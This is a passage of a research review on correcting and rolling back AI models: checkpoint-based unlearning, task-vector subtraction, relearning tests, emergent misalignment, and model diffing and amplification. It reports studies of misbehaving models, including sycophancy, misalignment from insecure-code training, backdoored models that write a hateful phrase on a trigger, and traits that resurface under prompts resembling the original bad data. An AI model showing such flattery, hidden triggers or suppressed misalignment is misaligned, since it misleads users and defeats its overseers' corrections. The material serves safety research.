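An archived checkpoint can also serve as the place to measure what bad data did. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, call their method Model State Arithmetic. The developer loads a checkpoint saved before the bad data entered, fine-tunes it on that data alone and records the change in its weights, called the *forget vector*. The corrected model is

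corrected = final model − α × forget vector,

where α is the strength. The developer can also train the old checkpoint on a sample of good data and add that change back, to protect knowledge that should stay.

The usual way to make a task vector for this purpose is to fine-tune the final model on the bad data. Rezaei and colleagues suspected that this gives a poor estimate of the data's effect, because the final model has already learned the data and mixed it with everything else. Fine-tuning the old checkpoint instead shows how the data changes a model that has not been trained on it.

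In one test the researchers trained models on documents with false information about well-known subjects, then asked 1,051 questions about those subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the false documents | 64.80 | 49.76 |
| Trained on them, no correction | 44.31 | 37.60 |
| Task vector from the final model | 44.50 | 38.47 |
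| Best of the other unlearning methods | 49.19 | 40.25 |
| Forget vector from the earlier checkpoint | 63.95 | 47.80 |

The forget vector recovered about 96% of the lost accuracy for Llama and about 84% for OLMo. The ordinary task vector recovered almost none for Llama.

The method did worse on a test that asked models to forget some of 200 invented authors. An AI judge compared each corrected model's answers with those of an ideal model that had never seen the authors. OLMo, corrected with the checkpoint saved just before the bad data, matched the ideal answer in only 42% of cases, compared with 30% for the best standard method.

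To test whether standard unlearning methods did worse than Model State Arithmetic only because they lacked an earlier checkpoint, the researchers ran five of them on earlier checkpoints and applied the resulting changes to the final model. All five then preserved less of the knowledge the model was meant to keep. One method's score for retained knowledge fell from 92% to 53% or 71%, depending on the checkpoint, while Model State Arithmetic scored 85% to 87%. This comparison covered one task and a small model with about one billion weights.

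The checkpoint's age mattered less than whether it had been trained on the bad data. When the researchers trained a model on text about invented authors, then on other text, then on the first text again, vectors from checkpoints saved before the first exposure worked best. A developer who uses a checkpoint saved between two exposures has the same problem as one who restores a model with an undetected trait.

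Rezaei and colleagues tested the removal of facts and books, for which a developer can list the documents responsible, but no such list exists for a habit produced by a reward signal. OpenAI could have fine-tuned an earlier checkpoint on the answers that mentioned goblins, for example, and subtracted the resulting change in weights, but these experiments don't show whether that would work for a stylistic habit.

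### Replacing one part of a model

A developer can restore only some of a model's components. Yoon, Yoo and colleagues tried this on models that had become worse at a task after an update, and proposed it as a fast form of rollback. In *Beyond Learning* (2026), they ran Phi-3-mini and its successor, Phi-3.5-mini, on the same mathematics problems and measured how strongly each internal module responded. They then took the modules whose responses differed most between the two models and copied them from the better model into the worse one, without any training.

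When answers were limited to 128 tokens (word fragments), the older model solved 30% of the problems and the newer one 16%. Copying 64 modules from the older model into the newer one raised its score to 26%. The test had only 50 problems, so correct answers rose from 8 to 13. The researchers tried five different numbers of modules on these same problems and reported the best result, which makes the gain look larger than it would be on new ones.

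The newer model may never have lost the ability. With a limit of 512 tokens, it was ahead by 40% to 36%, so the shorter limit may have cut it off before it reached its final answer. Yoon and colleagues tested only mathematical ability, so the transplant's effect on the rest of the model is unknown.

Their method assumes that the modules that respond most differently are the ones worth replacing. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, give a reason to doubt such assumptions. They planted invented facts in known parts of a model and calculated a score that located them almost perfectly. But changing the weights at that location was the better way to remove the fact for only 17 of 36 facts. Training added LoRA weights worked better for 35 of the 36. Finding where a model stores something is a different problem from finding where to edit it. Qian and colleagues instead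 rank parts of the model by the predicted effect of the actual edit, minus the predicted damage to other behaviour.

Sycophancy may be concentrated in so few of a model's weights that a very small edit can reduce it. Noël's *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* examined eleven open models with between 1 billion and 14 billion weights. It used a standard calculation to split a weight matrix, a table of weights within one layer, into directions ranked by how strongly each acts. In ten of the models, weakening the strongest direction in a single matrix steadily reduced sycophancy on forced-choice questions, and strengthening it increased sycophancy. These opposite effects are good evidence that the matrix influences the behaviour. But choosing between two answers is a narrow test, and it may miss the effusive praise that users noticed in GPT-4o.

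Noël's edit uses only the current model. A developer with an old checkpoint could also try copying back the one matrix, which would be the smallest transplant.

### Whether a trait can be separated from skills

The two-axis example assumed that the trait had a direction of its own. Early work by Ilharco and colleagues gives this some support. They found that task vectors for different image tasks were nearly perpendicular, so subtracting one should do little to the others. The exceptions were similar tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits and house numbers.

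Safety in language models seems harder to isolate. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared five Llama and Qwen models before and after safety training and found the directions in which each model's weights had changed most. If these directions were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should interact with them differently from useful fine-tuning.

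They tested this by fine-tuning the models on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful answers. Keeping only the part of the mathematics update that lay along the supposed safety directions improved the model more than an equal amount of update along random directions. Similarly, the harmful update made the model more harmful along the supposed safety directions than along random ones. Any change along these directions seemed to have a large effect.

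In a more realistic test, the researchers mixed 20% harmful examples into the mathematics data and then removed the part of the update that lay along the safety directions. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Removing the safety directions reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions did, but it reduced accuracy faster.

Removing sycophancy could also damage a useful behaviour. An assistant has to accept what a user says about many things, such as a change of plan or a correction to an earlier mistake. Researchers call this *in-context updating*. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) looked for the weights behind each behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It scored weights by how much removing them would suppress sycophancy and by how much it would disturb behaviour worth keeping, and concluded that sycophancy and ordinary updating partly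 depend on the same weights. This is compatible with Noël's result, because a single matrix can be important for both sycophancy and other behaviour. Removing the shared weights would risk making the model stubborn.

One response to this problem is to refine the vector before subtracting it. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that subtracting the unrefined vector, which had worked on GPT-2, could not effectively reduce toxicity in LLaMA-2-7B without harming other abilities. It then compared the toxic vector with those of seven unrelated fine-tuned models, including ones trained on physics books and Roman novels. The part they shared probably reflected general learning, so the method subtracted only the rest of the toxic vector. This reduced toxicity while preserving accuracy on tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

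In the two-axis example, the trait vector was (1, 3). If the other vectors show that all fine-tuning adds a step of 1 along the skill axis, the developer can subtract (0, 3) instead, which leaves the corrected model at (4, 0) with no loss of skill. This depends on finding other models that share the useful part of the vector but not the trait.

Another reply is that fine-tuning may leave the original safety behaviour largely in place. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) measured how the model's error changes as its weights move, a pattern called the loss landscape, before and after fine-tuning Llama-3 8B. The landscape for harmful content changed by 1.46%, and the one for general text by 20.37%. If the safe behaviour is still there, a developer can steer the model back to it without rebuilding it. But this argument helps more with restoring a lost behaviour than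 with removing a new trait, and it does not refute the finding of Ponkshe and colleagues that the directions overlap.

### How much to subtract

The developer has to choose how strongly to subtract the vector, and the best strength is rarely obvious. The copy of GPT-2 Large trained on toxic comments produced toxic text 57% of the time, far more than the original, so there was no reason to expect that subtracting its vector exactly once would be right. Ilharco and colleagues chose the strength by testing several values on data they had set aside. Rezaei and colleagues did the same, trying up to 25 combinations of strengths for the forget vector and the vector that protects good knowledge. Each combination requires arithmetic and a test but no new training.

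The outcome depends on how much damage the developer accepts. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) subtracted each task vector while requiring the model to keep at least 95% of its performance on a control task. This limit makes methods comparable but may stop a correction early. In the two-axis example, keeping 95% of the skill means keeping at least 3.8 of 4 units, so the developer could subtract only a fifth of the trait vector. That would leave the model at (3.8, 2.4), with 80% of the trait.

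A change to the weights also applies to every request, including those that give no occasion for flattery. Methods that work on activations can be more selective. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) found that subtracting a sycophancy direction from the activations at all times reduced sycophancy but consistently harmed the models' knowledge. Subtracting it only when sycophancy was present, and in proportion to its size, gave a better balance in three open models. However, activation methods require extra computation for every answer, whereas an edit to the weights requires none once it is made.

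### Models too far apart to combine

Averaging works only if the old and new models are closely related. In the two-weight network described above, for example, a copy with u = v = 2 and a copy with u = v = −2 both multiply their input by four. But their average has u = v = 0 and always outputs zero.

Training large networks from different random starting points can produce the same abilities with very different weights. Wortsman and colleagues noted that averaging the weights of two such networks usually gives results no better than guessing. Their models could be combined because one was a fine-tuned version of the other, and they found that accuracy stayed high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

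A developer that pretrains a new assistant from scratch therefore can't interpolate between it and its predecessor. If the two have different numbers of weights or layers, the developer can't even apply the formula. Yoon and colleagues could transplant modules only between models whose modules had matching names and dimensions.

Fine-tuning alone can also move a model too far. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) trained CLIP on pictures with parts hidden. Mixing the resulting model with the original at a = 0.5 had been nearly optimal for Wortsman and colleagues, but not in this case. The paper suggests that the new weights might have left the region where straight-line averaging works.

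Distance has a milder effect on Model State Arithmetic, which combines a vector from an old checkpoint with a much later model. OLMo had trained on about 4 trillion tokens before it saw the bad data. With a checkpoint from 500 billion tokens, the method still recovered two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the false documents. On the invented authors, the same checkpoint gave a score of 64% for retained knowledge, compared with 82% for the checkpoint saved just before the bad data. Rezaei and colleagues think the false documents were easier to undo with the older checkpoint because they changed the weights in a more distinctive way.

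### Damage that standard tests miss

A corrected model may look intact because the tests don't cover what it has lost. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP twice with different learning rates, and the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on altered images.

Corrections for sycophancy can have similarly uneven side effects. In *THESIS-MoE*, the selective method largely preserved the models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but lowered their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Testing only mathematics would have shown almost no damage.

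Testing only what a model forgets and remembers can be just as misleading. Of the methods that Rezaei and colleagues compared on the invented authors, RMU did best at both forgetting the chosen authors and remembering the others. But its answers about the forgotten authors matched those of the ideal model only 8% of the time, because it often refused to answer. Such refusals can reveal which authors someone wanted to erase. Rezaei and colleagues also warn that subtracting a vector could erase useful safety behaviour, which a test of the removed facts would not detect.

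A low score for the trait after subtraction is also ambiguous, because the trait may be gone or only hidden. To check for lost abilities, a developer should compare the corrected model with both the old and new versions, using questions that were not used to choose the subtraction strength. Comparing it with the old version shows whether the correction damaged abilities the model had before the update, and comparing it with the new one shows how much of the update survives.

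## Whether a removed trait returns

A corrected model may have lost a trait or only stopped showing it. These two kinds of model look the same in an ordinary test but can behave very differently once training resumes. The fifth premise of the case for rollback is that further training does not bring the trait back. Whether that holds depends on whether the model has lost the trait or only stopped showing it.

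### Never taught and trained out

A full rollback gives the developer a model that, as far as tests can show, never had the trait, while weight arithmetic and further training correct a model that already has it. Research on *unlearning*, which tries to make a model lose particular knowledge, makes a similar distinction. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) separates exact unlearning, after which a model behaves as if it had never seen the data, from methods that aim only to remove information from its answers. Most methods are of the second kind because exact unlearning usually takes too much computation for large models.

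A *relearning test* can tell the two apart. The developer briefly trains the corrected model on either a few examples of the trait or unrelated harmless text, then measures how quickly the trait returns. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes cases in which harmless data alone brings forgotten content back. It compares them with a model retrained without the forgotten data, which ideally recovers nothing from the same harmless training.

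Suppose a corrected model and an archived clean checkpoint each flatter users in 2% of answers, and the developer trains both on the same 50 flattering answers. If both rise to 6%, the corrected model behaves like one that never had the trait. If the clean checkpoint rises to 6% and the corrected model to 40%, the correction only hid the trait. This comparison makes an old checkpoint worth keeping as a control, even if the developer never intends to deploy it again.

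### The chess models

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of model comes from chess. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small language models on records of online games, with one token per move. They studied the skill of answering check, when a player must rescue the king, which is needed in about 7% of positions. For some models, training ignored errors on these replies, so the models were never trained on the skill itself, although the moves stayed in the text. The score was the probability a model gave to legal escapes, divided by the total probability it gave to legal escapes and to moves that left the king under attack.

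Marosi and Antal also removed the skill from models that had it. They continued training some of them without counting the replies to check, for either 8 million or 64 million tokens. On others they used *gradient ascent*, which changes the weights to increase the error on chosen examples, while ordinary training on everything else limits the damage. In the rest, they pushed the activations in check positions towards a random direction.

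They then trained the models on more games, still ignoring the replies to check. Within 12 steps, the models corrected by gradient ascent scored between 0.81 and 0.91, well above the 0.66 or so at which Marosi and Antal treat the skill as acquired. The scores of the models that had never had the skill changed by less than 0.03. This training did not teach either group the skill, so gradient ascent must have left most of it in the weights.

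The next experiment brought back the replies to check. Starting from the same probability of a legal move, models that had never been taught the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the target level as models that had once had it. When the researchers brought back only a tenth of the replies, 51 of the 52 corrected models reached the target, compared with 5 of the 13 never-taught models. Of those 51, 26 were already at the target when the replies came back.

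Marosi and Antal repeated the comparison with two other skills. One was closing rings in SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text, and the other was making English verbs agree with their subjects:

| Skill | Tokens needed by never-taught models, as a multiple of those needed by corrected models |
|---|---|
| Answering check in chess | 5 to 20 |
| Closing rings in molecules | 4 to 11 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.8 to 2.7 |

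The gap was small for verb agreement, where the corrections had not brought the skill down to the never-taught level. After the researchers pushed the molecule models' activations towards a random direction, 240 further steps of training without the ring-closing targets raised the models' score to 0.09 at most. Once the targets returned, however, the corrected models reached the required level within one to three steps. Training on unrelated data is therefore too weak a test, by itself, of whether removal lasts.

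These comparisons are informative because Marosi and Antal matched the models on *background loss*, the models' error in predicting everything except the skill. A model that is better in general learns a missing skill faster. A corrected model and an older clean checkpoint are not matched this way, so the corrected model might pick up flattery faster just because it has trained for longer. A developer can check for this by also teaching both models an arbitrary new habit and seeing whether the corrected model learns that faster.

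The removal experiments tested skills with right answers, in models with at most 300 million weights. A habit such as flattery may behave differently, because the rest of the training data may support it more or less than chess games support the rules of chess.

### Relearning tests on larger language models

Tests on larger models mostly concern knowledge, often measured with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) briefly retrained eleven corrected versions of Llama-3.1-8B. A version corrected with RMU, which pushes activations towards a random direction as in the chess experiment, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten questions, and a variant of RMU regained 30. Some versions regained little, but only because the correction had severely damaged their general abilities.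 Developers therefore also have to test a model's other abilities, since a model that fails to relearn may simply be damaged.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) made Llama 3.2 3B forget a set of facts, retrained it on 10% or 30% of them and tested it on the rest. The model recovered much of the rest. The retraining did not include those facts, so the model must have kept them. In most of the corrected models, even harmless retraining recovered some of the forgotten knowledge.

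Papers disagree on how easily further training on unrelated data brings back a removed trait. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) gave corrected versions of the model Zephyr-7B 200 steps of further training. Ordinary Wikipedia text returned versions corrected by two earlier methods to their original biology scores. The paper's own method, K-FADE, resisted Wikipedia text best but did not withstand training on related documents. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a small number of related samples completely restored the forgotten knowledge, but unrelated samples did not. The two papers used different correction methods, which may explain the disagreement. Developers can test corrected models with both kinds of data rather than rely on either result.

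A model that passes a relearning test may still contain what the developer tried to remove. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) found that the usual relearning tests failed to bring back forgotten categories in image classifiers. The paper's new test, which used the way the models still grouped images internally and needed only a few examples, did bring them back.

### Correcting a model with a little good data

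A small amount of further training can correct a model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps, using about 120 examples, the share of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to insecure code, reduced the share to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

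The main text of the paper reports no relearning test on these corrected models, but it does contain signs that some of the trait remained. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another subject may mainly suppress the spread of the misbehaviour, whereas data from the same subject reverses more of the original training. They also warn that light training may not correct other kinds of misalignment.

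Later work found that more of the trait remained. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, far more than Wang and colleagues used. In the standard test, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. But when the researchers added a system prompt about coding, which resembled the original insecure-code data, misaligned answers reappeared on two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave none. This shows that a model can pass the standard test with part of the trait still in place. It was not a test of relearning, since the weights did not change.

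The choice of good data also affects how far further training reduces a trait. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) studied models that gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time after training on bad medical advice. The models were then trained for 107 steps on one of several sets of 1,712 examples. Correct answers to the same medical questions reduced the rate to 2.4%, while ordinary chat data of similar length reduced it only to 14.9%. The paper does not establish whether the further training removed the tendency or suppressed it.

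Other experiments had mixed results:

- *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that good data brought GPT-4.1 almost back to its original level of harmfulness after misleading trivia training. Smaller versions stayed more harmful, even though their own ratings of how harmful they were had dropped.
- In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), the result depended on the method that had misaligned the model. For two of the methods, corrective training sometimes made the model less safe.
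- *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that corrective training works when it restores an ability that the harmful training damaged. One training task reversed the misalignment caused by two datasets that had weakened the matching ability, but not the misalignment caused by a third, which had improved it.

In the experiment closest to a relearning test of such models, Rao and colleagues found that a second round of risky advice could misalign a recovered model again. They do not report whether the second round worked faster than the first, which a relearning test also has to measure. So there is good evidence that a small amount of good data stops emergent misalignment from showing, but little on whether the trait is gone.

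### The pull back to pretraining

Further training may undo a correction because pretraining uses far more data than later training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this *elasticity* in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They treat a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. Under their assumptions, when a model trained on two datasets is then trained on a small third one, it gets worse at compressing the first two, at rates inversely proportional to their sizes. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data would deteriorate roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

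Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the weaker spring, which represents the alignment data, stretches further.

In one of two tests, researchers fine-tuned Llama models and saved a copy of each at three points. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. Training a later copy on an earlier one's answers gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. Some of the differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721), and an earlier copy's answers may simply be easier to predict.

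In the second test, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe or positive text, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models given the most examples in the first round scored best initially but lost their good behaviour fastest. The decline then slowed, which they attribute to the models nearing their pretraining behaviour. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

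Because of the cost, Ji and colleagues did not test elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment. Their proof also assumes a particular data distribution. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adopts their theory and extends it from whole datasets to individual training examples, so it builds on the original result more than it checks it.

If the theory is right, it also helps explain why a little good data worked so well on GPT-4o. The insecure code was a small, late addition, and most of the model's earlier training supported better behaviour, so the model would tend to return to that behaviour. Neither team tested this explanation. By the same theory, a trait acquired in pretraining would tend to return after later training removed it. In OLMo-3 7B, for example, the tendency to give way when a user disagrees jumped late in pretraining. A developer who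 trained it away afterwards could expect some of it to return with each new round of fine-tuning.

### Training again with the same cause

A restored checkpoint's weights stay fixed while it only answers users, so a removed trait can return only if the developer resumes training. In the earlier example of a mediocre poem, the combined reward signals slightly favoured the flattering answer, and they would do so whichever checkpoint was in training. If the developer resumes training from an old checkpoint with the same signals, training pushes the model towards flattery again, and the rollback has only delayed the trait by about as many steps as it took to appear.

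Repeated runs support this, at least when the cause is strong. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, three times for each dataset with different random seeds. All the datasets of wrong answers produced similar misalignment, while the datasets of correct answers produced none. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini also became more misaligned over the course of reinforcement learning in which a grader rewarded inaccurate answers, although the reward was only a number and contained no example of bad behaviour.

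When the cause of a trait is weaker, it is harder to predict whether the trait will return. In the insecure-code experiments by Schreiber and Goldstein, only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both runs. For one of these, Qwen3-235B, restarting the same training would delay the trait by only one or two dozen steps. For the other ten, a second run might show no misalignment by chance, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the rollback had solved the problem.

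How badly the trait comes back can depend on which checkpoint the developer restores. In the o3-mini experiments, a version without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the ordinary version under the same rewards. Restoring a checkpoint from before safety training and retraining it with the same faulty reward could therefore make the model worse than it was before the rollback. In supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o, however, safety training made little difference.

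A recent clean checkpoint may also acquire the trait faster than an old one. Marosi and Antal trained two seven-billion-weight web-text models, from different seeds, without teaching them the capitals of countries. They then taught them the capitals starting from several checkpoints. From the latest checkpoint, the models reached the target with 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens that a model learning from the start needed. From a checkpoint about two-thirds of the way there, they needed 11% and 12%. Returning to the latest clean checkpoint saves the most work, but if the cause is still present, the developer has the least time to notice the trait returning.

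A developer who removes most of the bad data and sees a clean test result may still be training the model towards the trait. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect data in different proportions. Misaligned answers became noticeable when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was wrong. But an internal pattern they call the "toxic persona" was already more active at 5% incorrect data, when tests still found no misaligned answers.

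### The fifth premise for each correction

The premise is most secure for a *full rollback* when the cause of the trait has also been changed. If the checkpoint predates the trait, the restored weights contain no learned trait for later training to uncover. The chess models that were never taught the trait barely changed when they trained on other data. If the cause is unchanged, the premise fails, often quickly, because a model that never had a trait can still learn it.

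For *partial reversal*, the premise probably fails if training continues. The closest evidence comes from unlearning, where none of the methods tested in the Gauss-Newton paper withstood fine-tuning. That evidence concerns knowledge, and a subtracted habit might be more stable. The developer can also repeat the correction. Adding the stored K-FADE update to a model after fine-tuning lowered its score on the hazardous questions again, even when the fine-tuning had used the forgotten material. Experiments on chess models suggest that such an update can stay useful for a long time. Marosi and Antal took the weight change that taught one model to answer check and added it to later checkpoints of the same run, which raised the probability of a legal move from between 0.40 and 0.48 to about 0.64. The same change had no effect on a model trained from a different seed, so a stored correction may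 be useless after a new pretraining run.

It has not been proven that a removed trait stays removed during further training. Corrected models behave well on ordinary questions, and the correction takes few resources, so it is a sensible first response when a developer needs to act quickly. But misbehaviour reappeared when prompts resembled the original bad data, and the studies of this kind of correction do not compare how fast a corrected model and a never-misaligned one learn the trait. Until someone makes that comparison, a developer should assume that the trait can return and test for it after every later round of training.

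## An old version as a fixed standard for new ones

A developer who tests a model after every round of training needs something to compare the results with. An archived model that never goes back into service is a steadier standard than the previous version, which may have picked up faults of its own. Developers can use the archived model to measure slow decline, search for new behaviour and restrain a model during training.

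### Small losses that add up

Suppose a company approves a release if it scores no more than 2 points below its predecessor on a test of honesty. If ten releases in a row each lose 2 points, all of them pass, and the last is 20 points worse than the model the company started with. The same can happen to a company that tolerates no loss, because small losses are hard to detect. Kaplan's test of dispositions could detect changes of about three points at best, so it would have missed each of these steps. Comparing the tenth release with the original model would reveal the whole loss.

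Medicine has the same problem. In a *noninferiority trial*, a new drug can be worse than an existing one by up to a set margin, which makes sense if the new drug is cheaper or has fewer side effects. But if each approved drug becomes the standard for the next, the drugs can gradually get worse, which statisticians call *biocreep*.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines whether it could also happen to diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration had so far approved only "locked" programs, which cannot change after approval, and was considering letting manufacturers update them under rules agreed in advance. Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer that keeps proposing new versions and compared several approval rules. They measured *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients the program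 identifies, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and at most 5 percentage points worse on the other.

In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the manufacturer alternated between the two. After two such updates both measures are 1.25 points lower, although each update was acceptable. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the specificity of the last approved version, averaged over 50 repetitions:

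| Approval rule | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 78.1% | 79.9% |

When each new version was compared only with the latest one, specificity fell by almost seven points in about nine updates. Comparing only with the first version largely prevented this but did poorly in the other simulation, where the first version was weak and a later version could lose much of the progress made since and still pass. A single old model therefore sets a minimum standard but does not protect later gains. Comparing with every approved version worked well in both simulations.

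The strict rule also slowed improvement. When the manufacturer proposed a much better version every round, specificity averaged 75.3% over the whole period under the strict rule and 77.0% under comparison with the latest version, though both ended at about 80%. The rules also assume that the patients stay much the same. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of versions change over time, the strict rule ended with a specificity of 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this harder problem, which chatbots also face because people's questions change.

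A developer needs more than one old version for comparison. OpenAI's October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna was more accurate than the August model but less accurate than a version that came between them, so a comparison with the August model alone would have missed the decline. The developer also needs the old weights, not just the old scores, because improving a test means running the old models on the new questions.

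### Finding behaviour that nobody thought to test

A score can reveal a decline only in what the developer measures, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. With *model diffing*, developers compare a new model with an ancestor to find what has changed, without deciding in advance what to look for.

The simplest way to compare a new model with an old one is to give both the same prompts and have another language model describe how the answers differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that an improved version of this approach performed about as well as a method that compares the models' internal features, and usually picked out more abstract differences. However, comparing answers can only reveal behaviour that appears in them, so it will probably miss anything that happens once in 10,000 conversations.

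A model's *logits*, the scores it gives every possible next token before they are converted into probabilities, can shift long before the chosen words change. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) ran a fine-tuned model and its base model over ordinary web text. At each position it noted the tokens whose logits fine-tuning had raised most, then counted which tokens came up most often. A model trained on cake recipes, for instance, may score "cake" higher even in text about something else.

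In models with planted biases, one pass of this method found words related to roughly a third of the biases. That is a useful start, since some teams in an earlier auditing contest with 52 hidden biases failed even after tens of hours of work. The method also picks up harmless leftovers from training. In one model, a whole group of the flagged tokens were fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. The method can probably find a habit tied to particular words, such as OpenAI's goblins, more easily than flattery, which uses ordinary words.

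### Amplifying the difference

A developer can also exaggerate the difference between two models until a rare behaviour becomes common. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) does this by changing the logits:

amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit),

where α sets the strength. As an invented example, suppose a model is choosing between a polite word and a rude one. The polite word has a logit of 5 in both versions, while training has raised the rude word's logit from 0 to 1. The chance of the rude word has gone from 0.7% to 1.8%, which is easy to overlook. With α = 2 the rude word's logit becomes 3 and its chance rises to 12%.

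Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, tried this in three settings:

| Model and behaviour | Ordinary answers | Amplified answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice that was 5% bad: harmful replies to an unrelated question | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of its reinforcement learning: compliance with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
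| A model trained to write a hateful phrase when a trigger appears in the prompt: the phrase without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The OLMo result matters most for rollback because amplification exposed the change after 5% of the reinforcement learning run, when going back would have discarded little training. Even at the end of the run, the ordinary model complied with the request only once in 100 attempts.

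The grader labelled some mild answers harmful, such as advice to file for divorce or to wait for a marriage to improve by itself, so these rates depend on a strict grader. The right value of α also varied widely, from 0.3 in the medical experiment to 20 for OLMo, and too high a value makes the text incoherent. Kocher and colleagues point out that some behaviours may emerge only at values where the text is already incoherent. Goodfire presents the method as a way to detect a behaviour, not to measure how common it is, because amplification overstates the rate by design.

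*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) presents a way to recover the true rate of a failure that developers have fine-tuned a model to suppress. In one example, Qwen3-8B had learned to compare secret codes in a fixed amount of time, because an attacker can otherwise learn a secret from small delays. The model typically had no failures in 2,000 answers. But that result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 670, so it can't show whether the fine-tuning helped.

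ALE reverses the changes that fine-tuning made to the logits and continues past the old model until failures are common enough to count. It then extrapolates back to estimate lower failure rates, using the observation that each step within a suitable range multiplies the rate by about the same factor. In the example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at a point 4.5 steps beyond the old model, and the corrected model is one step from the old model in the opposite direction. If each step multiplied the rate by five (an invented figure), the old model would fail about once in 11,500 answers and the corrected one about once in 58,000.

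The real factor comes from the same 1,024 answers. For each failed answer, a program calculates how quickly the answer's probability rises with amplification, and the average of these values gives the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate Reichherzer and colleagues measured directly. ALE could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000 by grading at most about 1,000 answers, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands.

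A factor of three is still a large error for a developer who wants to know whether a correction halved the failure rate. The method also needs a precise definition of the failure, so developers can use it to check for a failure they already suspect but not to discover new ones. And it requires every next-token probability from both models, which most outside auditors of closed models can't get.

### Comparing what happens inside

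Other methods compare the models' activations. Most need two closely related models, but Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) describes one that works on models with different structures, which would help a developer that pretrains each new assistant from scratch. The method breaks both models' activations into *features*, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea, and separates the features the models share from those found only in the first and those found only in the second.

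The researchers compared Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of the features found only in Qwen matched the rhetoric of the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it led Qwen to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and strengthening it produced highly pro-government statements. The tool found this feature in all five repetitions of the comparison and an "American exceptionalism" feature in Llama in four, but suppressing the Llama feature had no notable effect.

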